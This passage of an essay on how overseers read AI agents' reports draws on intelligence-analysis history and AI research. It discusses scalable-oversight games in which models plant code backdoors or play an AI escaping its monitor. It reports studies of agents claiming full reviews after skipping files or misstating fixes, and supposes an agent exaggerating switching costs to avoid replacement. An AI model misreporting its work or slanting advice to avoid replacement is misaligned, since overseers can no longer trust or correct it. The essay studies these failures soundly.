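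The manager has not seen the thousands of steps behind the page. By the end, the agent may be using labels it made up along the way, such as "the batch 7 problem," that only someone who followed the work would understand. She and the head of IT would have talked several times during a job of that length, but the page may be the only communication between her and the agent.

### When agents fail to pass on what they know

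In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied how often missing information of this kind leads to mistakes. They simulated customer service, with one AI model playing a customer and another playing an agent that could look up and change orders or flight bookings. Some agents had to write down thoughts that the customer could not see before each step.

In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the system could only cancel whole orders. An agent without the private notes told her this, and she decided to keep the order. An agent with the notes asked her to confirm the reason for cancelling but never mentioned the restriction, so she confirmed.

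The extra thinking often made results worse. On retail tasks, GPT-4.1's chance of succeeding in two separate attempts fell from 63 to 52 percent, although on airline tasks it rose from 31 to 41 percent. Messages to the customer did not reliably get longer with more thinking, and in several settings they got shorter.

To find out whether the missing information caused the failures, Li and colleagues took 214 failed runs by two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and paired each with a successful run of the same task. They looked for five kinds of information that the successful agent had given and the failed one had not:

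- corrections of something the customer wrongly believed
- the available options
- rules that limited the choice
- the consequences of each choice
- useful facts that the agent had looked up without being asked

They then went back to the customer's last decision before the agent changed any records. Another model rewrote the agent's message at that point to include the missing information, and the conversation continued from there. For comparison, they tried padding the message with extra words, adding the failed agent's private thoughts, and adding thoughts from a run in which a thinking agent succeeded.

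| Added to the agent's message | First change to the records corrected | Whole task rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words, no new facts | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed agent's private thoughts | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| The missing information | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Thoughts from a successful run | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Restoring the missing information nearly doubled how often the agent's next action was right, compared with padding. But that action was still wrong about 88 percent of the time, and the whole task succeeded barely more often than with padding. So missing information causes some failures, but these agents also failed for other reasons. Supplying the failed agent's private thoughts corrected the next action only slightly more often than padding did, which suggests that showing an overseer more of an agent's raw reasoning is a poor substitute for picking out what she needs.

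The failed runs most often lacked rules that limited the choice and corrections of false beliefs. An agent can tell that either is worth mentioning only if it keeps track of what the customer believes. The maternity unit is an example of both, because the plan doesn't allow it to move yet and the manager wrongly believes that the tests covered it.

Telling agents to disclose as much information as possible raised GPT-4o's success rate with private thinking from 52 to 58 percent, and DeepSeek's from 59 to 63 percent. That much disclosure fits in a chat but not on a 500-word page, and an agent that discloses everything breaks the other half of Grice's maxim, which is to say no more than needed. Newer models have also long overtaken these two, and a simulated customer may react differently from a person. The omissions here look like oversights, and deliberate omission is a separate problem.

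### Teaching the reader a new concept

Only simple facts were missing from those conversations, and the customer would have understood them at once. But sometimes the reader lacks the concept needed to make sense of a fact, and the briefer has to teach that concept.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. They tried to find ideas that the program uses and human players don't, and to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

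AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists, v. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with a worse line that it had considered, z⁻, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move t. In words, the concept has to be at least as present throughout the good plan as it is in the bad one. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

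The researchers tested each direction they found by trying to teach the concept it represented to a weaker student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions that used the concept. They kept a concept only if practice on some of these positions helped the student with others it had not seen, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because grandmasters' games could account for those concepts as well as AlphaZero's games could.

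Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. The researchers gave no explanations and didn't name the concepts. All four players improved, from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

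Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They tested only four players, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual. The researchers ruled out general improvement in the AI student by also training it on random AlphaZero positions, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters.

In this study, a correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. That standard is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning. In a hospital, learning to agree with an AI agent would be much less useful, because nobody has an equally clear record of when the agent is right. The grandmasters also had a lifetime of chess experience and spent a long time on each position, while the manager has a few minutes and no training in software.

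Words can help where examples alone would take too long. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new terms for concepts that machines form and humans don't have. But AI-written explanations don't always teach well. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned a problem-solving strategy for electrical circuits on their own, with a language model's explanations, or with an expert's short explanations, and then took tests on two related kinds of problem. The model's explanations scored well on automatic measures of quality but did not yet suffice to teach the strategy. Later models may explain better, but a good automatic score is weak evidence that a person has learned anything.

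A more direct test is to see what the reader can do afterward. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach its concepts in conversation, using examples and quizzes to find gaps. Researchers would then check whether the person can predict how the concept applies to a new case. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that AI systems adapt their teaching to what each scientist already knows and judge the result by whether the scientist can use what they learned to solve new problems.

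The hospital's agent could add a question of this kind to its page, such as what the next doctor will see if two nurses change the same allergy note in the same second. If the manager answers that the doctor will see both changes, she has not understood the fault, and the agent can explain it again before she decides. If she answers that one change may be gone, she has understood it, but she still has to trust the agent about how often it will happen.

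## What happens when the briefer is far more capable than the reader?

Leaders can argue with analysts because they often know the subject nearly as well, and some parts of it better. Robert Blackwill ran European and Soviet affairs on George H. W. Bush's National Security Council staff in 1989 and 1990. He told Davis in *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis* that he would spend weeks shaping the agenda for a visit by the German foreign minister, and then the CIA would send him a memo explaining why the minister was coming. In those two years he read no National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most formal joint product. But he relied heavily on analysts for the domestic politics of countries such as Germany, France and Italy, which he could have followed himself if he had had time.

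According to *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003), senior officials insist on being the "analysts of last resort" when nobody can know the answer, such as what a foreign ruler will do next. The worst arguments are over facts that could be known but aren't fully known, such as whether Iraq had helped al Qaeda. Davis advises analysts to let officials have the last word, partly because the president will blame the official if the judgment is wrong. An analyst who gives an outcome a one-in-four chance is ready to move on, while an official whose policy depends on that outcome may think it worth pursuing.

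### Why leaders overrule their analysts

*Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) explains why leaders and analysts clash even when both are competent. Leaders need confidence and public support, and an honest estimate can undermine both. They also like to believe that their policy is better in every respect. When the United States debated a ban on nuclear tests, supporters who worried about public health argued that a ban would also make the country safer, while opponents who worried about security came to believe that the tests did no harm to health. Analysts don't have to sell a policy or order soldiers into combat, so they find it easier to keep reporting the trade-offs.

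Jervis also defends leaders who overrule analysts. Many judgments about foreign governments rest on general beliefs about how states behave, and a leader's beliefs may be as good as an analyst's. John McCone, the doubter in the Cuban case of 1962, had the same evidence as his analysts and, according to Jervis, was no more careful with it. But he was convinced that the details of the nuclear balance affected world politics, so he expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to try to improve his position, and he was right to reject his analysts' judgment. McCone ran the CIA and was not a policymaker, but a well-informed leader can also test a judgment against a rival theory.

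A second example is harder to judge. Jervis thinks Ronald Reagan's team was probably right to discount assessments that the Soviet Union could withstand economic pressure. MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* shows that the agency had been describing a failing Soviet economy since the mid-1970s. MacEachin ran the CIA's Soviet office for much of the 1980s, so he is defending his own work, but outside economists who reviewed the record for Congress in 1991 also found most of the reports accurate. Both accounts can be true, since an analyst can see an economy declining and still doubt that foreign pressure would make much difference.

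George W. Bush's administration overruled its analysts on postwar Iraq and was wrong. Before the 2003 invasion, the agencies warned that resistance would continue and that it would be hard to get Iraq's rival groups to cooperate. The administration ignored these warnings, often said the opposite in public, and did not prepare to keep order or fight an insurgency. Vice President Dick Cheney had recognized years earlier that removing Saddam Hussein could throw Iraq into chaos. As he became more convinced that the war was urgent, he also came to believe that the aftermath would be easy, although the war's urgency was no reason to think so. Jervis says it would be hard to find two better-educated readers of intelligence than Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, so ignorance doesn't explain the mistake.

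Donald Trump received similar warnings before he attacked Iran in February 2026. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reports that American officials told him Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, strike American forces and survive an attempt at regime change. By late August, after six months of war and failed diplomacy, he was relying on sanctions and a blockade.

These leaders all understood the analysts well enough to form a rival view, and the danger was that they might prefer it for bad reasons. The hospital manager can form a rival view about the missing allergy notes, but not about the agent's timing tests.

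### What a review adds

Suppose 20 of every 100 summaries mislead and she wrongly flags 10 percent of the 80 sound ones, so that 72 sound summaries pass her review. How much protection the review gives then depends on her catch rate, the share of misleading summaries she flags.

| Catch rate | Misleading summaries that pass | Sound summaries that pass | Share of passed summaries that mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
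| 80% | 4 | 72 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 10 | 72 | 12.2% |
| 10% | 18 | 72 | 20.0% |
| 5% | 19 | 72 | 20.9% |

In general, if m is the share of all summaries that mislead, c is the catch rate and f is the rate of false alarms, the share in the last column is

m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)(1 − f)].

This is lower than m only when c is greater than f. With a catch rate of 10 percent, the manager stops two misleading summaries and sends back eight sound ones, which is no better than rejecting one page in ten at random. If her catch rate falls below 10 percent, as it could if misleading summaries read more smoothly than sound ones, her review does harm.

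The hospital's director may trust the page more because the manager approved it. But the manager can't tell how good her review is, because a misleading page she fails to catch seems as sound to her as an accurate one. To find out, she would need to review some pages with known faults and see how many she catches.

### Measuring oversight across a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens as the gap grows. They used AI models on both sides. A model called the guard tries to catch or stop a model called Houdini, which is usually more capable. They had models play four games:

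- In Mafia, five villagers, who are the guards, try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the guard picks the winner.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a working program so that one particular input produces a wrong output, and the guard reads the code and says whether someone has tampered with it.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI got out.

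They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the difference in ratings. At a difference of 400 points, the weaker player wins once in 11 games. Engels and colleagues also gave each model two ratings for each game, one as guard and one as Houdini, and looked at how these rose with general ability.

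The expected curve of a model's skill at a game against its general ability has three parts. Below some level of ability, the model can't play at all. Above it, skill rises steadily, then levels off once more ability no longer helps, as in tic-tac-toe. Results from a simple counting game fit this curve fairly well.

In the oversight games, the important question is which side gains more from being smarter. In Backdoor Code it was Houdini, because more capable models were better programmers and more often produced a backdoor that worked. Unexpectedly, they were no better at hiding it, and guards caught their working backdoors about as often as those of weaker models.

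The paper also examines whether a chain of models could cross a larger gap. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each model easier to oversee, but the chain works only if every step succeeds.

Suppose a guard beats an equally capable Houdini 10 times in 11, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. The guard then beats a Houdini 400 points above it half the time. If a model halfway between them is added, each of the two oversight steps succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. In a game where equally capable players are evenly matched, adding a model halfway across the same 400-point gap lowers the chance of success from 9 percent to 6 percent.

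For the four real games, Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps and estimated the chance of success at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses at random in debate is right half the time, while a guard who plays at random in the other games almost never wins.

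These estimates go beyond the data. The 14 models had ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so estimating for a gap of 400 required extending the fitted lines. The estimates also assume that more ability never stops helping, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that a model can be fully trusted as a guard once it has passed its own step. The experiments tested only single steps, with models instructed to deceive. Every guard was an AI model, so the results can't be used to estimate the hospital manager's catch rate. They do show that the same gap can matter much more in one task than in another.

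Work published in 2026 has mostly built on these results without repeating the games. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) offers a theory of how to allocate oversight, which it says the earlier measurements lacked. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees for agents that act over many steps.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to a test, and uses newer models. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, first without a critic and then with one. The critic helped in one pairing where the stronger model solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than the judge, but not in another where the difference was 8.7 points. Whether the critic helped depended on whether it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairings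 are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a single number for general ability leaves out much of what determines whether oversight works.

### When checking is easier than producing

For some tasks, an overseer doesn't need to be as capable as an AI agent, because checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes a moment. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line even if no person understands the idea behind it.

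The reply also applies to parts of the hospital's page. If the agent says that all the allergy notes have now arrived, the manager can check by comparing some patients' records in both systems. If 5 percent of the notes are still missing, a random sample of 60 patients has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing note. The check takes her an afternoon and requires no training in software.

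The manager can't check the claim about lost edits by hand, however. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one simultaneous edit in 10,000 will vanish, someone would have to test about 30,000 of them and see no losses. She must therefore trust either the agent's reasoning or a test program that she can't judge any better. Even a perfect test would support the claim only if its edits resembled those that nurses make at a real shift change.

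A claim is easy to check when it comes with short, conclusive evidence, or when it would soon be obvious if the claim were false. A claim that nothing is wrong is hard to check. To clear a program, a guard in Backdoor Code has to rule out every input that might trigger a fault, while Houdini needs only one. The manager faces the same difficulty in checking a summary's claim that there are "no other serious problems", or its choice of which findings to leave out. To check that choice, she would have to go through all 40 findings herself, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

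Some tasks reverse the usual order by being easy to perform and hard to verify. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), drawing on work by Zhu and colleagues, says that human oversight has the most trouble keeping up with these tasks. For example, an AI agent can write a confident forecast of next year's politics in seconds, but the reader has to wait a year to check it.

Another reason for caution is that, in a study by Elasky and colleagues, the gap between how well a critic solved problems and how well it recognized correct solutions did not predict where the critic would help. The judges needed a critic that was better at checking solutions than they were, even if it was no better at checking than at solving.

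An agent can sometimes make its claims easier to check. The hospital's agent could ask the manager and a nurse to change the same test record in the same second. They would see one of the changes disappear, and the manager would know that the fault is real.

### Plans that a commander can't follow

The problem is worst when the AI's answer is better because it is unlike anything a person would have chosen. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), which draws on experience in the US Army and its War College, begins with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Ulysses S. Grant wanted his army to leave its supply lines and march between two enemy forces. William Tecumseh Sherman, an excellent general, thought the plan was reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

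Hill and Blair expect advanced AI systems to propose plans that look wrong to experienced officers. They argue that the more original the plan, the less a commander will understand it at first sight. The system can explain the plan, but the explanation may be reassuring and have little connection to how the system arrived at it, and nobody has time to check during a battle. The commander must therefore either act on a plan that seems to make no sense or reject it and risk losing to an enemy that trusts its machines. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders lost time questioning the logic of AI recommendations.

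The power to overrule an AI system loses its value as the system becomes much more capable than the commander it reports to. Suppose the commander answers yes-or-no questions correctly 65 percent of the time, the system does so 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the commander is right 44 percent of the time, so a disagreement is a good reason to reconsider. If the system improves to 99 percent, they still disagree on about a third of the questions, but the commander is right in fewer than 2 percent of those disagreements. Overruling the system would then nearly always make things worse, but a commander who never overruled it would provide no check. This assumes that the system reports its best answer. If it sometimes has a reason not to, the commander can't identify those cases from the content of its answers.

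The example of Vicksburg makes trust look easier than it is. Sherman knew Grant well, and he was Grant's subordinate, so the decision wasn't his to make. Vicksburg was also a bold plan that worked, and a commander who can't follow a plan can't tell whether it will succeed as Vicksburg did or fail as Operation Market Garden did in September 1944. Dwight Eisenhower approved that operation, an attack deep into German-held territory that was to end at a bridge in Arnhem. Shortly before it began, codebreakers learned that the Germans had more and better troops in the area than the Allies had expected. Jervis writes that the Allies would not have approved the operation if they had known this earlier, but by then reversing the decision would have been too damaging politically. They went ahead, and the soldiers who parachuted in at Arnhem suffered heavy losses.

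Hill and Blair would show commanders only plans that several independently built AI systems agree on, and would call in a human when the systems disagree. This helps to the extent that the systems don't share mistakes. The commander still wouldn't understand the plan, but would have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on the systems' explanations.

### How much better can a briefer be?

Part of the commander's dilemma comes from board games. Hill and Blair point to a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that experts took for a mistake until it helped beat one of the world's best players. But Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a definite result. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) that strategy has none of these features and that no amount of computing power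 will supply them.

Some of the limits Brenner describes are practical. Countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, and adversaries plant false information, which AI now helps them produce in bulk. Before the Cuban missile crisis, American spy planes did not fly over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the risk. He thinks a system that has learned only from the past would tend to repeat the analysts' mistake of relying on Soviet precedent.

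His deeper point is that the future isn't settled yet. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until a forecast for a distant date is useless. Politics is even harder to forecast, because governments react to one another's moves, while the weather doesn't react to how people prepare for it. Even a machine more powerful than any human brain would therefore give its leaders probabilities, and some of its warnings would be wrong.

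The argument about history is the weaker one. Human experts made the Cuban error too, and McCone avoided it by reasoning about Khrushchev's motives, with no better data than they had. Brenner's argument doesn't show that an AI system couldn't reason the same way. The argument about the future is stronger, and it implies a limit on how far ahead of its reader a briefer can get. If the available evidence supports a 70 percent chance that a government will fall, no briefer can honestly give a higher number, and a leader who has followed the country for years may already have a similar estimate. The gap can be much larger in software or engineering, where better reasoning can settle a question that looks open to everyone else.

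## Do analysts have no stake in the decision, and what stake might an AI agent have?

A briefer has a stake when one decision would suit them better than another, regardless of the evidence. Analysts usually seem to have no stake. They earn the same salary whether or not the president goes to war, which gives leaders a reason to trust them more than a general who wants a bigger budget. But analysts have opinions about wars, and intelligence agencies sometimes report on programs they run themselves.

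### When analysts favor a policy

Most research on politicization deals with leaders who press analysts for a convenient answer, as in the Tren de Aragua case. *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) examines bottom-up politicization, in which intelligence officers slant their work on their own initiative. They might do it to please a leader, win promotion, or help a policy they favor prevail.

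His best-documented American case comes from the Vietnam War. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists argued with other agencies, and later with their own colleagues, over whether North Vietnam was supplying its forces through Sihanoukville, a port in officially neutral Cambodia. The economists said Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would not permit it. Nobody had hard evidence at first, but even as signs of the shipments accumulated, the economists kept their view until mid-1970, when the officers who had overthrown Sihanouk showed Washington proof.

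Some of the people involved later told a CIA historian that they had believed the American military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia, and that they were determined not to give it an excuse. The historian concluded that policy preferences had reinforced the intellectual biases behind the mistaken estimates. These analysts had nothing to gain personally, but they feared a wider war, which one reading of the evidence made less likely.

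Their opponents may have done the same. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, recalled that officials stressed the port's importance if they favored attacks in Cambodia and played it down if they opposed them. He also thought CIA analysts were gloomy about the war partly because a hopeful forecast that proved wrong could do them great damage, while a pessimistic one carried little risk. Such an incentive would slant forecasts even if the analysts had no opinion about the war.

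Nixon complained about this repeatedly. In 1969 he told intelligence officers to separate facts from opinions in their briefings, because "I'm the only one who has to run." A year later he said anyone who deliberately distorted a report should lose their job, though he accepted that the distortion was sometimes subconscious. A subconscious bias is harder for a reader to detect than a lie, since the analyst believes the slanted report and defends it sincerely.

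No one knows how often this happens. Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer who has written about politicization, expects it to be rare because analysts who tried it would be taking a self-defeating risk. Warner answers that pressure from leaders is also risky and self-defeating, yet leaders still apply it. He also warns against taking leaders' complaints at face value, because leaders have interests of their own. George W. Bush wondered whether analysts were trying to influence policy when a 2007 estimate made Iran's nuclear program look less threatening than he thought it was. At the time, his diplomats were trying to build international pressure on Iran.

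In Warner's most extreme example, Yuri Andropov ran the KGB in 1979 and also sat on the Politburo, where he helped make policy on Afghanistan. The KGB's intelligence supported his preference for intervention, and the Soviet army invaded. Western governments try to prevent this by keeping analysis and policy apart, but that separation does little when an agency both runs a program and reports on how well it works.

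### The CIA's account of its interrogation program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons overseas. It used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding and keeping people awake for up to 180 hours, on at least 39 of them. Two outside contractors developed and led the interrogations. The White House, the Justice Department and Congress all had to decide whether to let the program continue, and they depended on the CIA for much of what they knew about it. The agency was therefore reporting on its own work, as an AI agent often does.

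*Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study* (Feinstein, 2014), a speech to the Senate by the committee's chair, describes how the Senate's investigation of CIA interrogations began. The CIA had videotaped interrogations of two detainees and destroyed the tapes in 2005, shortly after its lawyers raised concerns that Congress might find out about them. When The New York Times revealed this in 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told the committee that the agency's written cables were "a more than adequate representation of the tapes." Committee staff read the cables and found descriptions of brutal, round-the-clock interrogations. A year earlier, Hayden had mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the techniques as minimally harmful.

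In March 2009 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 14 to 1 for the full review that became its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The study draws on more than six million pages of CIA records, which a small group of staff spent almost four years reading. The records included cables, emails, chat messages and internal memos, as well as material the CIA had used to brief others. The staff could therefore compare what officers told one another at the time with what the agency later told its overseers.

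To test whether the program had worked, the staff examined 20 of the successes that the CIA cited most often. The agency's own standard was that coercion had produced "otherwise unavailable" information that stopped an attack or led to a capture. Feinstein told the Senate that none of the 20 cases met it. In each case, the government already had enough information from other sources, or the detainee's information played no role, or the supposed plot was not a real threat.

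According to HeraldNet's *Competing claims of torture effectiveness*, the CIA said that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, had provided the first reporting on Dhiren Barot, a British plotter known as Issa. A document for the president cited the case as an example of how well waterboarding worked. The committee found that a British investigation had identified Issa and that Mohammed was not the first source.

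Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, which reproduces the committee's main findings, includes direct evidence that the CIA had a stake in decisions about its interrogation program. In 2005 the deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center told a colleague that the agency had to "get out and sell" its story, or Congress "cuts our authorities, messes up our budget." In briefings to White House officials, the CIA argued for keeping its interrogation techniques and warned that people would die if the program ended. The Justice Department, which had to decide whether the techniques were legal, relied on the agency's description of them and did not check it independently.

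CIA officers often wrote that the techniques were failing to make detainees cooperate or to produce accurate information, but the agency did not share these doubts with outsiders. Feinstein said that analysts also sometimes gave orders about interrogations, so the problem can't be blamed entirely on the people who ran the prisons.

### The replies from the CIA and Republican senators

The CIA (2014) released its reply, written in June 2013, when the study came out. The agency conceded that it had never carried out a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked, and that it had let the contractors who helped design and apply them take part in judging their effectiveness. Those contractors had a stake in the program they helped evaluate.

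The CIA rejected the committee's conclusion that the program had produced no unique intelligence that disrupted plots or saved lives. Fortune (2014) reported that current and former officials credited the program with much of the information behind later successes against al Qaeda's leaders. But in its reply, the CIA took no position on whether other methods could have produced the same information, saying the answer "will forever remain unknowable." That is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier assurances that the information could not be obtained any other way.

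The agency also denied deliberately misleading anyone. It admitted to a limited number of statements that were inaccurate, imprecise or below its own tradecraft standards. In a separate fact sheet, the CIA said the record did not support the inference that it had conspired to mislead Congress.

Both the agency and the committee's Republicans objected that the staff had interviewed nobody. The Washington Times (2014) quoted the Republicans as saying this led to "significant analytical and factual errors." Feinstein said that a criminal investigation had exposed potential witnesses to prosecution, so the CIA would not instruct its employees to take part. The staff relied instead on earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history program, including one with George Tenet, who ran the agency when it took in most of the detainees.

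The critics also questioned the committee's motives. Chambliss, its senior Republican, called the study "ideologically motivated." According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), John Brennan had called it a "prosecutor's brief" before he became the CIA's director. Chambliss and his colleagues did not investigate the program themselves, and Document Afterlives notes that they presented their views as a critique of the study.

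Someone who reasonably suspects Democrats of wanting to find fault with a program that began under a Republican president can still check the same cables to see whether a British investigation identified Issa before Mohammed mentioned him. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It is much harder to establish from documents what the CIA's briefers believed when they spoke, which is why the argument about intent outlasted the argument about many of the facts.

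### Four stakes an AI agent might have

An AI agent doesn't have an agency budget to protect, but its reports could still favor one decision over another for at least four reasons:

- **Looking successful.** The hospital's agent might say that its preparations are complete because people and training systems reward reports of finished work.
- **Avoiding replacement.** If the manager asked whether another AI system should take over the job, the agent might exaggerate the cost of switching.
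- **Its own opinions.** The agent might lean toward caution or toward speed regardless of what the hospital prefers.
- **Its developer's interests.** The agent might favor software from the company that built it.

None of these requires an AI agent to want anything in the way a person does, because training alone can make a slanted report more likely.

### Looking successful

The best evidence concerns agents that claim to have done more than they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called OverclaimBench, released in September. Agents were given folders of files to review in five realistic tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems or a collection of mathematical proofs for errors, with one to four defects hidden in each task. All the files fit within the amount of text each model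 could handle at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room.

The study tested twelve models, mostly 20 times on each task. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. By a generous standard, a file counted as opened if the transcript showed that even one line unique to that file had appeared in front of the agent. Another AI model then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files.

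In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those runs, it wrote a misleading report, either claiming a full review or not disclosing the gap. That rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
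| Left files unopened and did not say so | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The unread files explain most of the difference. Agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in front of them, and 2 percent of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

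In these tests, 988 reports mentioned no gap in the review, but the agent had opened every file in only 366 of those cases. If the hospital manager's agent behaved like these, a report that mentioned no gap would reflect a complete review just over a third of the time.

More capable models were no more honest about incomplete work than weaker ones from the same company. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 tests in which they either required agents to hand parts of the work to other agents or forbade it. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file, but when they still left files unopened, 83 to 100 percent of their reports were misleading, depending on the model.

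These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large folders and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

Misleading reports were less frequent in ordinary work, but still common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) examined reports from real conversations between software developers and their agents. One researcher compared each report with the records of the work that preceded it, and another checked the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. About 55 percent of all OverclaimBench runs ended in a misleading report, though that test measured only how much the agents had read.

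The unfaithful claims in this count included statements that went beyond the evidence as well as false ones. In one conversation, a developer complained that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code and said that it "ensures tables exist." The errors came back when the developer restarted the program. The agent's code threw away every instruction that began with a comment, which included every instruction for creating a table.

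In a separate collection of cases, users challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Sorting out these problems took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Those users had noticed the problem, which may be unusual. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about different ways agents fail, and the failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

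### Greenblatt's explanation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had argued in April that these failures follow a pattern he calls "apparent-success-seeking," in which AI systems try to look as if they have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he relies mainly on his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely defined tasks, they would skip the difficult parts and then list everything they had done, sometimes with check marks. If they mentioned an omission at all, they might put it in a section on limitations, worded so that a reader wouldn't realize they had skipped part of the task.

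Greenblatt suspects the models had learned a mixture of habits that scored well in training because graders couldn't easily check the hardest work. He doesn't think they were pursuing a hidden plan or sabotaging his work. When he asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. This suggests the information was available to the model when it wrote the misleading report, but a determined liar would be unlikely to admit the omission so readily.

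His evidence is informal, and he says that the way he uses AI, giving models unusually hard tasks and letting them run for a long time on their own, makes these problems more common. He put the chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70 percent. The OverclaimBench results came five months later and showed that the problem persisted in newer models, although the tasks were different from his.

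OpenAI has tried to correct the incentive by training an earlier model, o3, on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, and it reported that this reduced false claims. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models came after that work and still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs. They suggest that graders may reward a convincing report over an honest one. Another possibility is that the training tasks were easy enough for models to finish whatever they claimed to have finished, so training never taught them the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it.

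### Why a false report doesn't show intent

Suppose the hospital's agent writes that it compared all 12,000 test records in both systems, but its transcript shows that it compared only 9,000. It may have miscounted, or failed to notice that a program stopped early. It may have learned to end every report with a claim of success, or it may have meant to deceive the manager. All four explanations produce the same mismatch between report and transcript. OverclaimBench and the study of 435 reports both measure that mismatch, so neither shows which explanation is correct. Smyth and colleagues defined an overclaim this way to avoid having to guess what a model intended.

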